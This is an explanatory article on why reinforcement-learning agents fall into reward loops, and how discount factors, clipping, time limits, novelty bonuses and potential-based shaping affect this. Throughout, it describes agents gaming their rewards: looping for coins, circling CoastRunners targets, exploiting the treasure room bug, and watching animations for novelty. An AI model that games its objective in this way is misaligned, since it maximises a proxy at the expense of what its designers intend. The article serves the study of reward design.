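The prize arrives after five intervals of 100 steps, so it is worth 10g⁵. The last column of the table is for a different version of the game, in which the prize doesn't end play and the agent can earn another 10 points every 500 steps.

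| Discount factor | A coin every 100 steps | One prize after 500 steps | A prize every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.999 | 9.5 | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| 0.9999 | 99.5 | 9.5 | 195.0 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the coins are worth almost nine times as much as the single prize. A designer who thinks the agent is too impatient might raise the discount factor, but this narrows the gap only up to a point. The ratio falls to about three to two at 0.999, then rises to more than ten to one at 0.9999. The prize is never worth more than 10 points, while the value of the loop grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

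The coins are worth more than the prize at every discount factor. The prize comes closest at about 0.9978, where it is worth 3.3 points and the coins are worth 4.0. Doubling the prize to 20 points would make it the better choice only for discount factors between about 0.9948 and 0.9993, so both less patient and more patient agents would still collect coins.

If one more coin is worth delaying the prize, the agent will keep collecting coins and never go for the prize, because it faces exactly the same choice after each coin.

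Patience does help when progress also earns repeated rewards. With a prize every 500 steps, progress becomes worth more than the coins once the discount factor γ passes about 0.997. For a very patient agent, the value of any repeating reward is roughly its average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. Coins bring in 0.01 points per step and prizes 0.02, so prizes end up worth about twice as much. If each coin were worth 3 points, the loop would again be worth more than progress.

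Montezuma's Revenge has many nearly identical levels, so it resembles the version with repeated prizes. With the time limit removed, the best run that Ecoffet and colleagues reported in 2019 finished 1,441 levels and scored 18,003,200 points in 28.7 hours, or about 174 points per second. Collecting a 1,000-point jewel in a treasure room more than once every 5.7 seconds would have scored faster, but the researchers do not say how quickly the jewels reappear.

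These calculations apply only if the agent knows about both rewards. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random will probably find a coin 100 steps away long before it finds a prize 500 steps away. Once it has learned to return to the coin, it spends less time elsewhere. It can therefore settle into a loop even when progress would have brought more reward.

### Time limits and clipped rewards

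Episodes in most experiments have a time limit, which caps what a loop can earn. Suppose the agent in the invented game doesn't discount rewards and has to choose between the coins and the single prize. In 500 steps it can earn 5 points from coins or 10 from the prize, and it needs 1,000 steps to earn 10 points from coins. With a limit between 500 and 1,000 steps, the prize would therefore be the better choice.

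Ecoffet and colleagues tested their policies with a limit of 400,000 frames, or 100,000 decisions, which was the default in the software they used. With that much time, an agent free to leave the loop could collect 995 coins and still reach the prize. Finishing the game would add only 10 points to those 995, so learning to finish would barely raise the agent's score. The agent would also have to learn when to leave the loop, which is difficult for a network that sees only the screen unless the game displays a clock.

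Shortening the frame limit cuts off legitimate play as well as loops. Many of the best agents that Ecoffet and colleagues trained with game-specific knowledge were still alive and finishing levels when they ran out of frames. A limit short enough to discourage jewel-collecting might have stopped them on an early level.

Pitfall has a 20-minute timer, which Mhammedi and Cohan disabled during their search by resetting it to 19:59 at every step. They restored it to train and evaluate the policies. Removing a time limit could be risky in a game with a reward loop, but Pitfall has only 32 treasures and a maximum score of 112,000 points, so no repeated action can earn points forever.

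Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 lets researchers use the same training settings for games with very different scoring, but it also changes the rewards' relative sizes. In the invented game, clipping reduces the prize from 10 points to 1 and leaves the coin unchanged. Even if the prize returned every 500 steps, it would yield only 0.002 points per step, compared with 0.01 for the coins. Clipping therefore leads even a patient agent, which would otherwise have chosen the prizes, to choose the loop at every discount factor.

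Clipping in effect replaces the score with a count of scoring events. This favours small, frequent rewards over large, rare ones, so it often favours a loop over progress. But it can also discourage a loop that earns 1,000 points at a time, by removing its advantage over smaller rewards for progress.

Clipping caused a different problem in Pitfall, where treasures are worth 2,000 to 5,000 points and penalties can be as small as one point. After clipping, avoiding a one-point penalty matters as much as finding a treasure, and penalties are far more common. Ecoffet and colleagues found that this made learning nearly impossible, so they multiplied every reward by 0.001 instead, which kept rewards small but in proportion. They kept clipping for Montezuma's Revenge, partly so they could keep standard training settings.

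### Searches get caught too

Go-Explore and Go-With-Uncertainty explore without training a policy, so they have no discount factor and no learned behavior. Both can still get stuck in loops because they use points to decide which discoveries to keep.

Go-With-Uncertainty ranks copies by score and uses unfamiliarity only to break ties, so a copy that has just entered an unexplored room ranks below one that has one more point but is in the most familiar room. An agent trained on the sum of score and novelty bonus could prefer the unexplored room if the bonus were large enough to make up for the missing point.

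In most of the game this strict ranking does little harm. Rewards are so rare that many copies have the same score, and the least familiar one leads. When Mhammedi and Cohan chose at random among the surviving copies instead, the search never finished the first level. But a loop supplies points regularly, so ties become less common and unfamiliarity affects the choice less. The search then stops exploring, even though the part of the program that measures novelty still works.

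The search for Montezuma's Revenge used four groups of 32 copies, 128 in all. One looping copy could take over all of them as follows:

1. The copy earns a reward. The program stops its burst of random moves immediately and saves its state, so that it can't lose the reward by dying a moment later.
2. The copy now has the highest score in its group. Whenever another copy in the group dies, the program replaces it with the leader.
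3. After 10 to 20 bursts of moves, the program resets the whole group to the leader's state, including copies that are still alive and exploring elsewhere.
4. At the start of the next round, the program compares the groups. It resets every group whose best score is lower than the overall leader's.

Each burst lasts 5 to 15 decisions, so a round takes at most 300 decisions, or 20 seconds of play. Mhammedi and Cohan do not report seeing a takeover of this kind, but they report that the middle-room bug trapped the search on one level, as one would expect from these rules.

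The search also backtracks poorly. To save memory, the program deletes saved states that no current copy occupies or descends from, including those of abandoned explorers. If a whole group of copies dies, the program moves each one back only one to three saved states at a time.

In the invented game, these rules can do worse than an impatient agent. A copy heading for the prize earns no points for 500 steps, while a copy that stays near the coin takes the lead after 100. The program would probably overwrite the first copy before it arrived, even if the prize were worth a million points, because the search ranks copies only by the points they have already earned. A discounting agent that had learned about the prize would take its size into account.

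A loop is less likely to take over Go-Explore completely because a higher-scoring route replaces only the older route to the same situation. The program doesn't insert the new route into its routes to later situations, so a loop can inflate the score in one part of its archive of routes without erasing legitimate routes elsewhere.

But a loop still makes Ecoffet and colleagues' program more likely to choose a situation again. When the program finds a better route to a situation, it resets its count of how often it has chosen that situation, since the new route may open new possibilities. Under their formula and settings for Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge, a situation that the program has already chosen and seen many times has a selection score of about 1. Resetting the count raises the score to about 4.2 until the program next chooses that situation. So when an agent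 returns to the same situation with another jewel, that situation becomes roughly four times as likely to be picked, although the agent has gained only points.

Removing points from the ranking would make Go-Explore worse at Pitfall. With game-specific knowledge, it had found every room and almost every distinct situation in that game after about two billion frames. Its best score kept rising for roughly another billion because it continued to replace poor routes with ones that collected more treasure or lost fewer points. The same rule favours a loop in Montezuma's Revenge, but the supply of treasure in Pitfall is fixed.

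If the route recorded during the search earns some of its points from a loop, the loop can also affect the policy trained afterwards. The agent has to match the route's score, so it may have to use the loop too or earn those points another way.

### Why designers add rewards that can loop

The simplest way to avoid the coin problem would be to reward only the prize, but designers often can't do this because the agent might never find the prize. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes a common case in which a reward that matches the real goal exactly, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else, gives the agent very little to learn from. Designers therefore replace it with a *dense reward*, which gives feedback much more often.

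Every reward or penalty a designer adds reflects a judgment about what matters, and that judgment may be wrong. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to find survivors after a disaster. Survivors are rare, so the reward for finding them is sparse. Suppose the designer also penalizes the robot for damaging itself, because robots are expensive. Early in training, moving around is much more likely to cause damage than to find a survivor, so the robot may learn to stay where it is, much as agents in Pitfall learned to stand still.

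Rewards for partial success carry the opposite risk, because the agent may be able to earn them repeatedly. If the coin in the invented game appeared only once, it would be a useful hint, because the agent would earn one extra point on the way to the prize and then move on. If the coin keeps reappearing, the agent has a reason never to leave. The three targets in the CoastRunners lagoon had this effect on OpenAI's boat. A designer who reads only the reward function can miss the problem, because the timer that restores the coin may be in another part of the program.

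Game makers let items return because a player who wasted a key in Montezuma's Revenge would otherwise be stuck, and a racing course with no targets left on the second lap would be dull. People get bored of repetition, and most want to see the next level. A game designer can rely on this when deciding how many points an item should give, but a researcher who uses the score as a reward cannot.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people start using it as a target. In ordinary play, points are a reasonable guide to progress in Montezuma's Revenge, because a player who has scored more has usually opened more doors. But training and search optimize for the highest score, which may come from very unusual play. The best routes Go-Explore found, for example, often used the treasure room bug, which hardly any ordinary player would have triggered.

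In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out that a reward can combine several things the designer cares about, such as avoiding collisions and saving fuel, and that an agent may trade one for another. A car might save fuel by accelerating less, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. If the designer has weighted the two correctly, this should almost never happen, because a crash is so much worse than wasted fuel. It is more dangerous to reward something that merely tends to accompany good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, because an agent can collect more and more of that reward while its driving gets worse.

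Their advice is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". This is good advice if the designer can make the agent learn from outcomes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the outcome would be finishing a level, which researchers spent years trying to get an agent to do.

### What the rewards for driving looked like

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. At least 13 rewarded or penalized behaviour that is only correlated with good or bad driving. For example, designers rewarded cars for overtaking or steering straight, and penalized them for changing lanes. A car penalized for changing lanes may stay beside a dangerous driver.

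They examined 10 of the publications in detail, often by writing to the authors, and could test the reward functions from nine. They compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

They also calculated how safe a car had to be before its reward function favoured driving over staying parked. With invented numbers, suppose that arriving is worth 100 points, crashing costs 50 and staying parked earns 0. If p is the chance of arriving, driving breaks even when

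100p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/3. Under this reward, a car that crashed on 60 per cent of its trips would be better than a parked one. The published rewards had the same weakness. Even the most cautious of the nine would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a study of a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

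A realistic penalty for crashing can stop an agent from learning to drive, because an untrained agent crashes often and soon learns that not moving is safest. Knox and colleagues accept this, but they argue that the designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. With either approach, the final reward can describe what the designer wants.

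None of these calculations involves a loop, but the mistake is closely related. On its own, a penalty of 50 for a crash looks severe, just as 1 point for a coin looks trivial. The problem appears only when someone adds up the rewards over a whole trip or game.

### How trial and error hides a loophole

Researchers behind eight of the publications told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams had used trial and error. They chose several things to measure, gave each a weight and added them up. Then they trained an agent, watched what it did and changed the weights or what they measured until they were satisfied.

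Trial and error does catch obvious loopholes. Knox and colleagues found no car in this literature that circled endlessly for points, and they suspect this is because a designer who saw such behaviour would change the reward and try again. Smaller faults are easier to miss. In the racing-game study, the reward encouraged the car to stay near the centre of the track, so it never learned the best line through the corners. The car still completed the task, and its driving showed no obvious fault.

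Trial and error can also give a designer false confidence, because it tests the reward with one learning algorithm and for a limited time. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to adjust the reward. If so, a loop that takes long training to discover may appear only in the final agent. A test run may also miss the loophole by chance, as could easily have happened with the Q\*bert bug.

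When Knox and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no research on the effects of this method. Several of them then worked with Booth on a controlled study in which experts designed rewards under conditions meant to resemble their normal work. Booth and colleagues found evidence of overfitting, meaning that a reward suits the setup in which the designer tested it but may work badly elsewhere. A researcher who switches to a better learning algorithm may therefore get worse behaviour from the same reward. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward was adjusted to suit one of them.

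The study also found that experts typically judged one state and action at a time, comparing each with the others. This helps to explain loops, because a learning algorithm maximizes the sum of the rewards over time. Hitting a target in a boat race is better than missing it, and picking up a coin is better than leaving it. A designer who checks these judgements one by one will find nothing wrong with either, but neither covers what happens when the agent repeats the action a thousand times.

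Published papers often leave out the information another researcher would need to find the mistake. Only one of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Without the last three, nobody can work out whether a loop earns more reward than progress, as the coin example shows.

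Many of the papers also judged their agents by measures other than return, such as how often the car crashed. These measures are useful, but they can't explain a failure on their own. A car may crash often because the agent didn't learn to maximize its reward, or because the reward itself is flawed. If the agent also earns a high return, the designer should suspect the reward.

Knox and colleagues object to changing the definition of success so that a particular agent can achieve it, but they accept some adjustments made after watching an agent. If an unexpected behaviour shows the designer that the reward fails to measure something important, they consider a change reasonable as long as it only corrects the measurement. They also accept extra rewards that the designer keeps separate from the true reward and uses only to help the agent learn.

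### Who is to blame for a hack?

Knox and colleagues object that the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" unfairly blame the agent, which has correctly maximized the reward it received. They prefer the word "loophole", which places the fault in the rules.

Go-Explore's search supports their objection, because it had no policy when it found the treasure room bug, let alone an intention to deceive anyone. It kept high scores because the researchers had programmed it to.

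It isn't always fair to blame the person who chose the reward either. The treasure room bug dates from the 1980s, and nobody could have found it by studying the scoring rules. "Reward hacking" is still a useful name for the outcome, as long as it doesn't imply a motive.

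## What goes wrong when an agent is rewarded for novelty?

A novelty bonus gives the agent a second reward to maximise, and agents have found loops that exploit it too. The bonus should shrink as a place becomes familiar, so an agent going round in circles should soon stop receiving it. But if something in the game keeps looking new, the agent can keep collecting the bonus.

### How a program measures novelty

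At each step the agent receives r = e + i, where e is the game's own reward and i is the novelty bonus. In a game with few states, a program can count the visits n to each state and set i = 1/√n. The bonus is then 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth, so a loop through familiar states yields a smaller bonus on every lap. Ten thousand visits to one state yield a total bonus of about 199, while collecting ten thousand 1-point coins yields 10,000.

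Counting visits to states fails when each state is a picture. Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an agent sees only a small portion of the possible states during training. Nearly all states therefore keep a count of zero and earn the same bonus, even those that closely resemble a familiar state. Sasikumar instead estimated a count from the features that states share, so a new screen made of familiar parts earns a small bonus.

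Random network distillation (RND) replaces the count with a prediction error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a *target* network, whose random weights never change. It turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x) that have no meaning in themselves. A second network, the *predictor*, produces its own list f̂(x), and training adjusts its weights to bring the two lists closer together. The bonus is the squared distance between them:

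i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor trains only on screens that the agent has visited, so its error should be largest on unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on pictures of handwritten zeros mixed with one other digit. Its error on new examples of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training set grew. The test also showed that ordinary training did not teach the predictor to copy the target on every possible picture, which could happen in principle and would eliminate the bonus.

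In Montezuma's Revenge, the novelty bonus faded largely as intended. Agents trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. Their scores rose for a while because they needed keys to reach new rooms, and picking up keys earns points. Scores then fell because picking up a key had become routine and earned almost no bonus, so the agents had no reason to keep doing it.

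Burda and colleagues counted novelty bonuses from later games as part of the agent's return, so that it would risk a difficult jump to see what lay beyond. They did not count the score from later games, because an agent could then take a reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this forever. A bug once made the program count later scores too. According to OpenAI's announcement of RND, the team found the bug because the agent's estimates of its future score looked suspiciously periodic.

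### Static, coin tosses and doorways

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong, and a bonus based on prediction error rewards the agent in all four cases. The bonus is meant to detect only the first, in which the network has had too little practice on similar examples. The outcome may also be random, the network may lack the information or capacity to predict it, or training may have failed to find the best predictor.

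Randomness caused trouble for the older kind of curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for errors in predicting the next screen from the current screen and its action. Suppose the agent can watch a coin toss at every step, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error, and so a bonus, of 0.25 every time, however long the agent watches. With a discount factor of 0.99, these bonuses add up to about 25, so the agent will leave only if it expects a larger discounted total elsewhere.

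Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never walks away. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991, the same year he first proposed rewarding prediction errors. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports an experiment in which researchers put a television in a maze and gave agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, but after long enough training some agents did learn to collect the maze's reward consistently.

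Montezuma's Revenge is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result. Researchers add randomness by making the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of its current one. These *sticky actions* stop an agent from memorising a sequence of button presses. They also make doorways unpredictable, because an agent at the edge of a room can't know whether its next step will take it through.

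When Burda and colleagues trained an agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, it went back and forth between two rooms. A precaution against memorisation had made this loop rewarding. The agent scored 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for RND. Similar behaviour appeared in Pitfall and in Private Eye, another Atari game.

RND avoids the doorway problem because its predictor learns to match the target network's output instead of predicting what happens next. Both networks receive the same screen, and the target always gives the same output for the same screen. The networks can also have the same structure, which ensures that the predictor can learn those outputs. OpenAI concluded that these choices make RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

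Random network distillation (RND) can still reward an agent for watching television static. A television that alternates between two pictures would soon stop earning the agent a reward, since the predictor can learn both. But static is different every time, and if the predictor can't generalise from one burst to the next, each burst counts as new. Mhammedi and Cohan, who used RND in their own search, acknowledge that it can keep assigning high novelty to random images.

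### Watching the flowers in Pokémon Red

An agent playing Pokémon Red found a supply of new images, though no prediction was involved. In this long role-playing game, a player may take tens of thousands of actions before earning a significant reward, such as the badge for beating a gym leader. Whidden, a programmer, wanted the agent to explore the map and described the result in an account that Dharna and colleagues quote.

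Whidden's program kept a collection of shrunken screenshots. At every step it compared the current screen with the closest match in the collection. If the two differed by more than a set threshold, the agent earned a reward and the program added the screen to the collection. The agent could therefore earn only one reward for a screen and any others that looked nearly the same.

At first this worked well. The agent quickly left the room where the game begins and went outdoors. Then it stopped exploring and stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, animated flowers and walking characters kept producing combinations that the program had not stored. It was easier to stand there and collect the rewards than to walk to the next town.

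A small scene with ten objects that move independently, each with four possible appearances, can produce 4¹⁰ different screens, or just over a million. Rewarding the agent only once for each screen therefore does little to limit how much reward it can collect there.

Whidden raised the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. The agent could no longer earn repeated rewards from the animations, and it went on to explore the rest of the map. The fix was easy because a new area in Pokémon Red changes much more of the picture than a moving flower does. In a game like Pitfall, where many rooms look alike, a threshold high enough to exclude animation might also exclude a new room.

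Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap required the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation and an agent that observes raw pixels. An agent told only that flowers were present, and not their exact shape and colour, would not have been trapped by this scene. But they warn that the agent might then find new ways to trigger the novelty reward in those simpler descriptions. They also expect that in more complex problems designers will find it harder to work out what is attracting the agent.

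### Dancing with skulls

Once an RND agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behavior in Pitfall. They suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach, so the agent has experienced them less often than safe ones.

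The way rewards were counted probably encouraged the agent to risk its life. An agent that loses a life normally misses out on points it might have earned later, but this one had already collected the points it had learned to get. Its novelty bonuses also continued into the next game, so dying did not end them.

Dancing with skulls is better described as exploration by an agent that has run out of new places to go than as reward hacking. The agent is wasting its time if the goal is to finish the level, but it isn't giving up points it knows how to get, and close encounters with skulls are the kind of rare experience the bonus was meant to encourage. In an episode that Burda and colleagues plotted, the bonus jumped when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy or passed a difficult obstacle, and an agent needs both skills to reach new rooms. The doorway agent, by contrast, learned nothing from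 its thousandth crossing. Dancing with skulls would count as reward hacking if the bonus for it never faded, but Burda and colleagues do not report measuring whether it does.

The effect of rewarding novelty depends on the game. OpenAI's announcement describes earlier agents that trained on prediction errors alone, without being told the aim of the game. In Pong, the agent tried to prolong the rally instead of winning. In Bowling, it outplayed agents that had trained on the clipped score, and the researchers think it was drawn to the flashing scoreboard that follows a strike. The scoreboard would have attracted the agent as a noisy television does, but the agent had to play well to see it.

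The RND agent ran out of new places to explore because it used its keys too early. The first level has four keys and six doors. Each key opens any one door, and the last room is behind two doors. To enter it, an agent must save two keys by passing up two doors that are easier to find and give points immediately. The bonus for unknown rooms was too small and too distant to outweigh those points. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level.

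### Repairs to the bonus

An early fix, also from 1991, rewards the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction errors. The agent can't get better at predicting static, so watching static brings no reward. Burda and colleagues object that measuring improvement takes a lot of computation, which makes the method hard to use at scale.

Another repair ignores whatever the agent can't influence. The program learns to identify the agent's action by comparing the screens before and after it, and measures novelty only in the features that help with this. This excludes static, since no action affects it. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* notes that researchers defeated this method by giving the agent a remote control. The agent's action then caused the picture to change, even though the new picture was still random.

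*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) measures novelty as distance, so that an agent isn't rewarded for flipping through television channels with a remote control. An observation is new only if the agent would need more than a certain number of steps to reach it from anything in its memory. According to *A Short Survey On Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), one network compresses the current observation into a short code, and a second compares that code with each code in memory and estimates whether the two are close or far apart. If the observation is far from all of them, the agent earns a bonus and the program stores the new code. Each picture on the television is one button press away from the last, so none of them counts as new, however often the agent changes the channel.

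This depends on the second network estimating distances correctly, including for images it has not encountered before. The memory also starts empty in every episode, so although walking in a circle earns no bonus after the first lap, the same walk earns the bonus again in the next episode. This keeps the bonus from running out, but it also rewards the agent repeatedly for visiting places it already knows.

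*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) describes a more recent method, BYOL-Hindsight, which is meant to remove the randomness from the prediction error by replacing prediction with reconstruction. After each step, one network produces a hidden variable from what happened. The program then tries to reconstruct the outcome from the previous situation, the action and this variable, and rewards the agent for the remaining error. If the variable could contain anything, it would hold the whole outcome and the error would always be zero. Another network, called a critic, prevents this by pushing the variable to be independent of the situation and the action.

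The hidden variable can record whether a coin landed heads or tails, because the result doesn't depend on what the agent did. The reconstruction then becomes perfect and the bonus disappears. But if a door opens only for an agent holding a key, the outcome depends on the situation, so the program has to learn the rule, and the agent earns a bonus until the program has learned it. If the critic is too lenient, the hidden variable can contain information the program should have had to learn, and the agent stops exploring places it hasn't understood.

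### Taking the bonus out of the reward

Go-With-Uncertainty, the 2026 search that uses RND only to break ties, never trains an agent to maximise novelty. The policy trains afterwards on the game's rewards alone. Ties are common, so a random image could still mislead the search, but the policy would earn no reward for watching it.

Mhammedi and Cohan compared their policies with Go-Explore and with three agents trained on novelty bonuses, including MEME, a strong agent from 2022.

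| Method | Restores saved games? | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | No | 8,152 | −3 |
| MEME | No | 9,429 | 7,821 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | No | about 14,517 | about 16,211 |
| Go-Explore, without game-specific knowledge | Yes | 43,791 | 6,945 |
| Go-With-Uncertainty | Yes | 196,312 | 101,972 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the search's average score is 24 times that of RND. Separating exploration from training can't explain the whole difference, because the search also had the advantage of resets. The BYOL-Hindsight scores were read off a graph, and the other competing methods' scores come from their original papers.

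The policies also had more experience than RND. Each learned from ten searches of 400 million frames and then trained for 15 to 20 billion more, while most of the RND experiments ran for about two billion. But when Burda and colleagues trained RND for 16 billion frames, it averaged only 10,070 points, so more training would not have closed the gap.

A score depends on more than the quality of the bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) combined several bonuses with the same learning algorithm and tuned them all on Montezuma's Revenge. An agent with an older bonus based on estimated counts reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames, matching agents with the newer ones. The test used only RND's bonus, without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had found critical to their result.

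None of these repairs removes a loop from the game's own score. Even a perfect novelty bonus fades, and the agent is then left with whatever the score rewards. Some shaping rewards provably leave the best policy unchanged, but that means they also preserve a loop if the loop is the best policy under the score. Mhammedi and Cohan still needed separate safeguards against the middle-room bug and the treasure room curse. An agent that explores better also reaches more of the game, including more of its loopholes. RND agents seldom had a chance to use the treasure room curse because they only occasionally finished the first level.

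## Can helper rewards be added without creating loops?

Helper rewards, also called shaping rewards, can create loops, but a formula published in 1999 prevents this under certain conditions. Under the formula, an agent that earns a reward for making progress has to give it back if it loses that progress.

### A bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal and could ride away without a penalty.

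Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a row of four states leading to a goal worth 100 points. Each step that doesn't reach the goal loses the agent 1 point. If a designer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the agent gains a point every time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can earn more than 100 points by pacing for long enough.

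The designer can fix this by also deducting 3 points for each step back. The agent then loses 2 points for each round trip it paces, as it did without the helper reward.

### Rewarding a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

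F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. To find out what F adds to the return, take a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and discount each reward as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every potential except the first and the last. After n moves, the total is

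γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If play goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent can't choose its starting state, so the helper reward changes every policy's return by the same amount. The same policy is therefore still the best, and any nearly optimal policy remains so.

Ng and colleagues also proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that any other kind of added reward may produce a worse policy unless the designer assumes more about the task. The one exception is multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them, which does not change how policies rank. In games that can end, however, adding a constant to every reward can change how long the agent plays.

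### The formula in a corridor

The table compares F with a naive bonus of 1 point for every step forward in a corridor. Positions are numbered from 1, and each position's potential is its number. The last row discounts the second step, as the agent would when computing its return.

| Move | Naive bonus | F with γ = 1 | F with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | +1 | +1 | +0.98 |
| From 2 back to 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.01 |
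| Round trip | +1 | 0 | −0.0199 |

The agent gains a point on every round trip with the naive bonus, but gains nothing with F. At γ = 0.99, pacing loses 0.0199, the same amount the agent would lose by standing still at position 1 for two steps. The losses match because the formula's total depends only on where the agent starts, where it ends and how many steps it takes.

F has to use the same discount factor as the agent. If a designer left γ out of F while the agent discounted at 0.99, the agent would gain 1 on the way out and lose only 0.99, after discounting, on the way back. Each round trip would then be worth 0.01, so the agent would again be rewarded for looping.

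The potential can also express progress through a series of tasks. Klassen describes a test in which an agent had to collect numbered flags in a grid, in order, before going to the goal. One potential that Ng and colleagues tried was

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, completing the third subgoal raises the potential from −20 to −12, so without discounting the agent earns 8 points. It can't earn them twice, because it can't complete the same subgoal again. In a game where the agent could drop a flag and pick it up again, dropping it would cost those 8 points.

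### What happens when the game ends

The cancellation leaves one potential at the end of the path, γⁿΦ(sₙ), which doesn't shrink to zero in a game that ends. An agent could therefore gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. Designers usually fix this by setting the potential of every final state to zero.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this includes the state in which a program cuts off an episode because time has run out. Suppose the corridor ends at position 10, where the agent earns 1 point and the game ends. There is no discounting, and the goal has the required potential of zero. The agent earns 8 points of helper reward for walking from position 1 to position 9, then loses 9 on the last step. With the point for reaching the goal, its return is 0.

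If the designer forgets about the time limit, the agent can do better by stopping at position 9 and waiting, because it keeps its 8 points. If the designer treats the time limit as an ending, the waiting agent loses 9 points there too and finishes with −1. Reaching the goal is then better by exactly 1 point, as under the original reward.

When the discount factor is 1, the theorem also requires every policy to reach a final state eventually. Otherwise some returns might not converge to a finite number, and we couldn't use them to compare policies.

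### The same best policy, but not always faster learning

A large penalty on the final step does not change which policy is best, but it can mislead an agent that is still learning. In the corridor, an agent that reaches the goal for the first time receives 1 − 9 = −8 points. It may avoid the goal for a while, until it learns that it would lose its earlier gains anyway.

The designer can avoid this by subtracting 10 from every potential, so that position 1 has a potential of −9 and the goal has 0. Without discounting, every step towards the goal, including the last, now earns 1 point of helper reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stands still at position 1 earns 0.09 points at every step. After discounting, standing there forever earns a total of 0.09 / 0.01, or 9 points, exactly the same helper reward as walking to the goal. A fully trained agent therefore has no reason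 to prefer standing still, though a partly trained one may take a while to learn this.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) helps explain why the benefits are temporary. Many algorithms keep a *Q-value* for each state and action, an estimate of the return the agent will get if it takes that action. Wiewiora proved that using F has the same effect on the updates as adding the potentials to the initial Q-values and training on the original reward. The potential gives the agent better or worse first guesses, and experience gradually replaces them.

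Müller and Kudenko tested how much an agent's initial value estimates matter. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid to the opposite corner. They used each state's true value under the best policy as the potential, which should be the best guidance available. Every best action then gets a shaped reward of zero, and every other action gets a negative one.

With all initial Q-values set to 1 or to −1, the agent failed to settle on a good policy within 100,000 training steps. When the values start at 1, every action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it keeps switching to untried ones. If they start at −1, it can find a mediocre action better than expected and keep repeating it. Starting at zero led to fast progress, but the results stayed unstable for much longer because the agent couldn't distinguish the best actions from those it hadn't tried. A slightly pessimistic starting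 value solved that problem.

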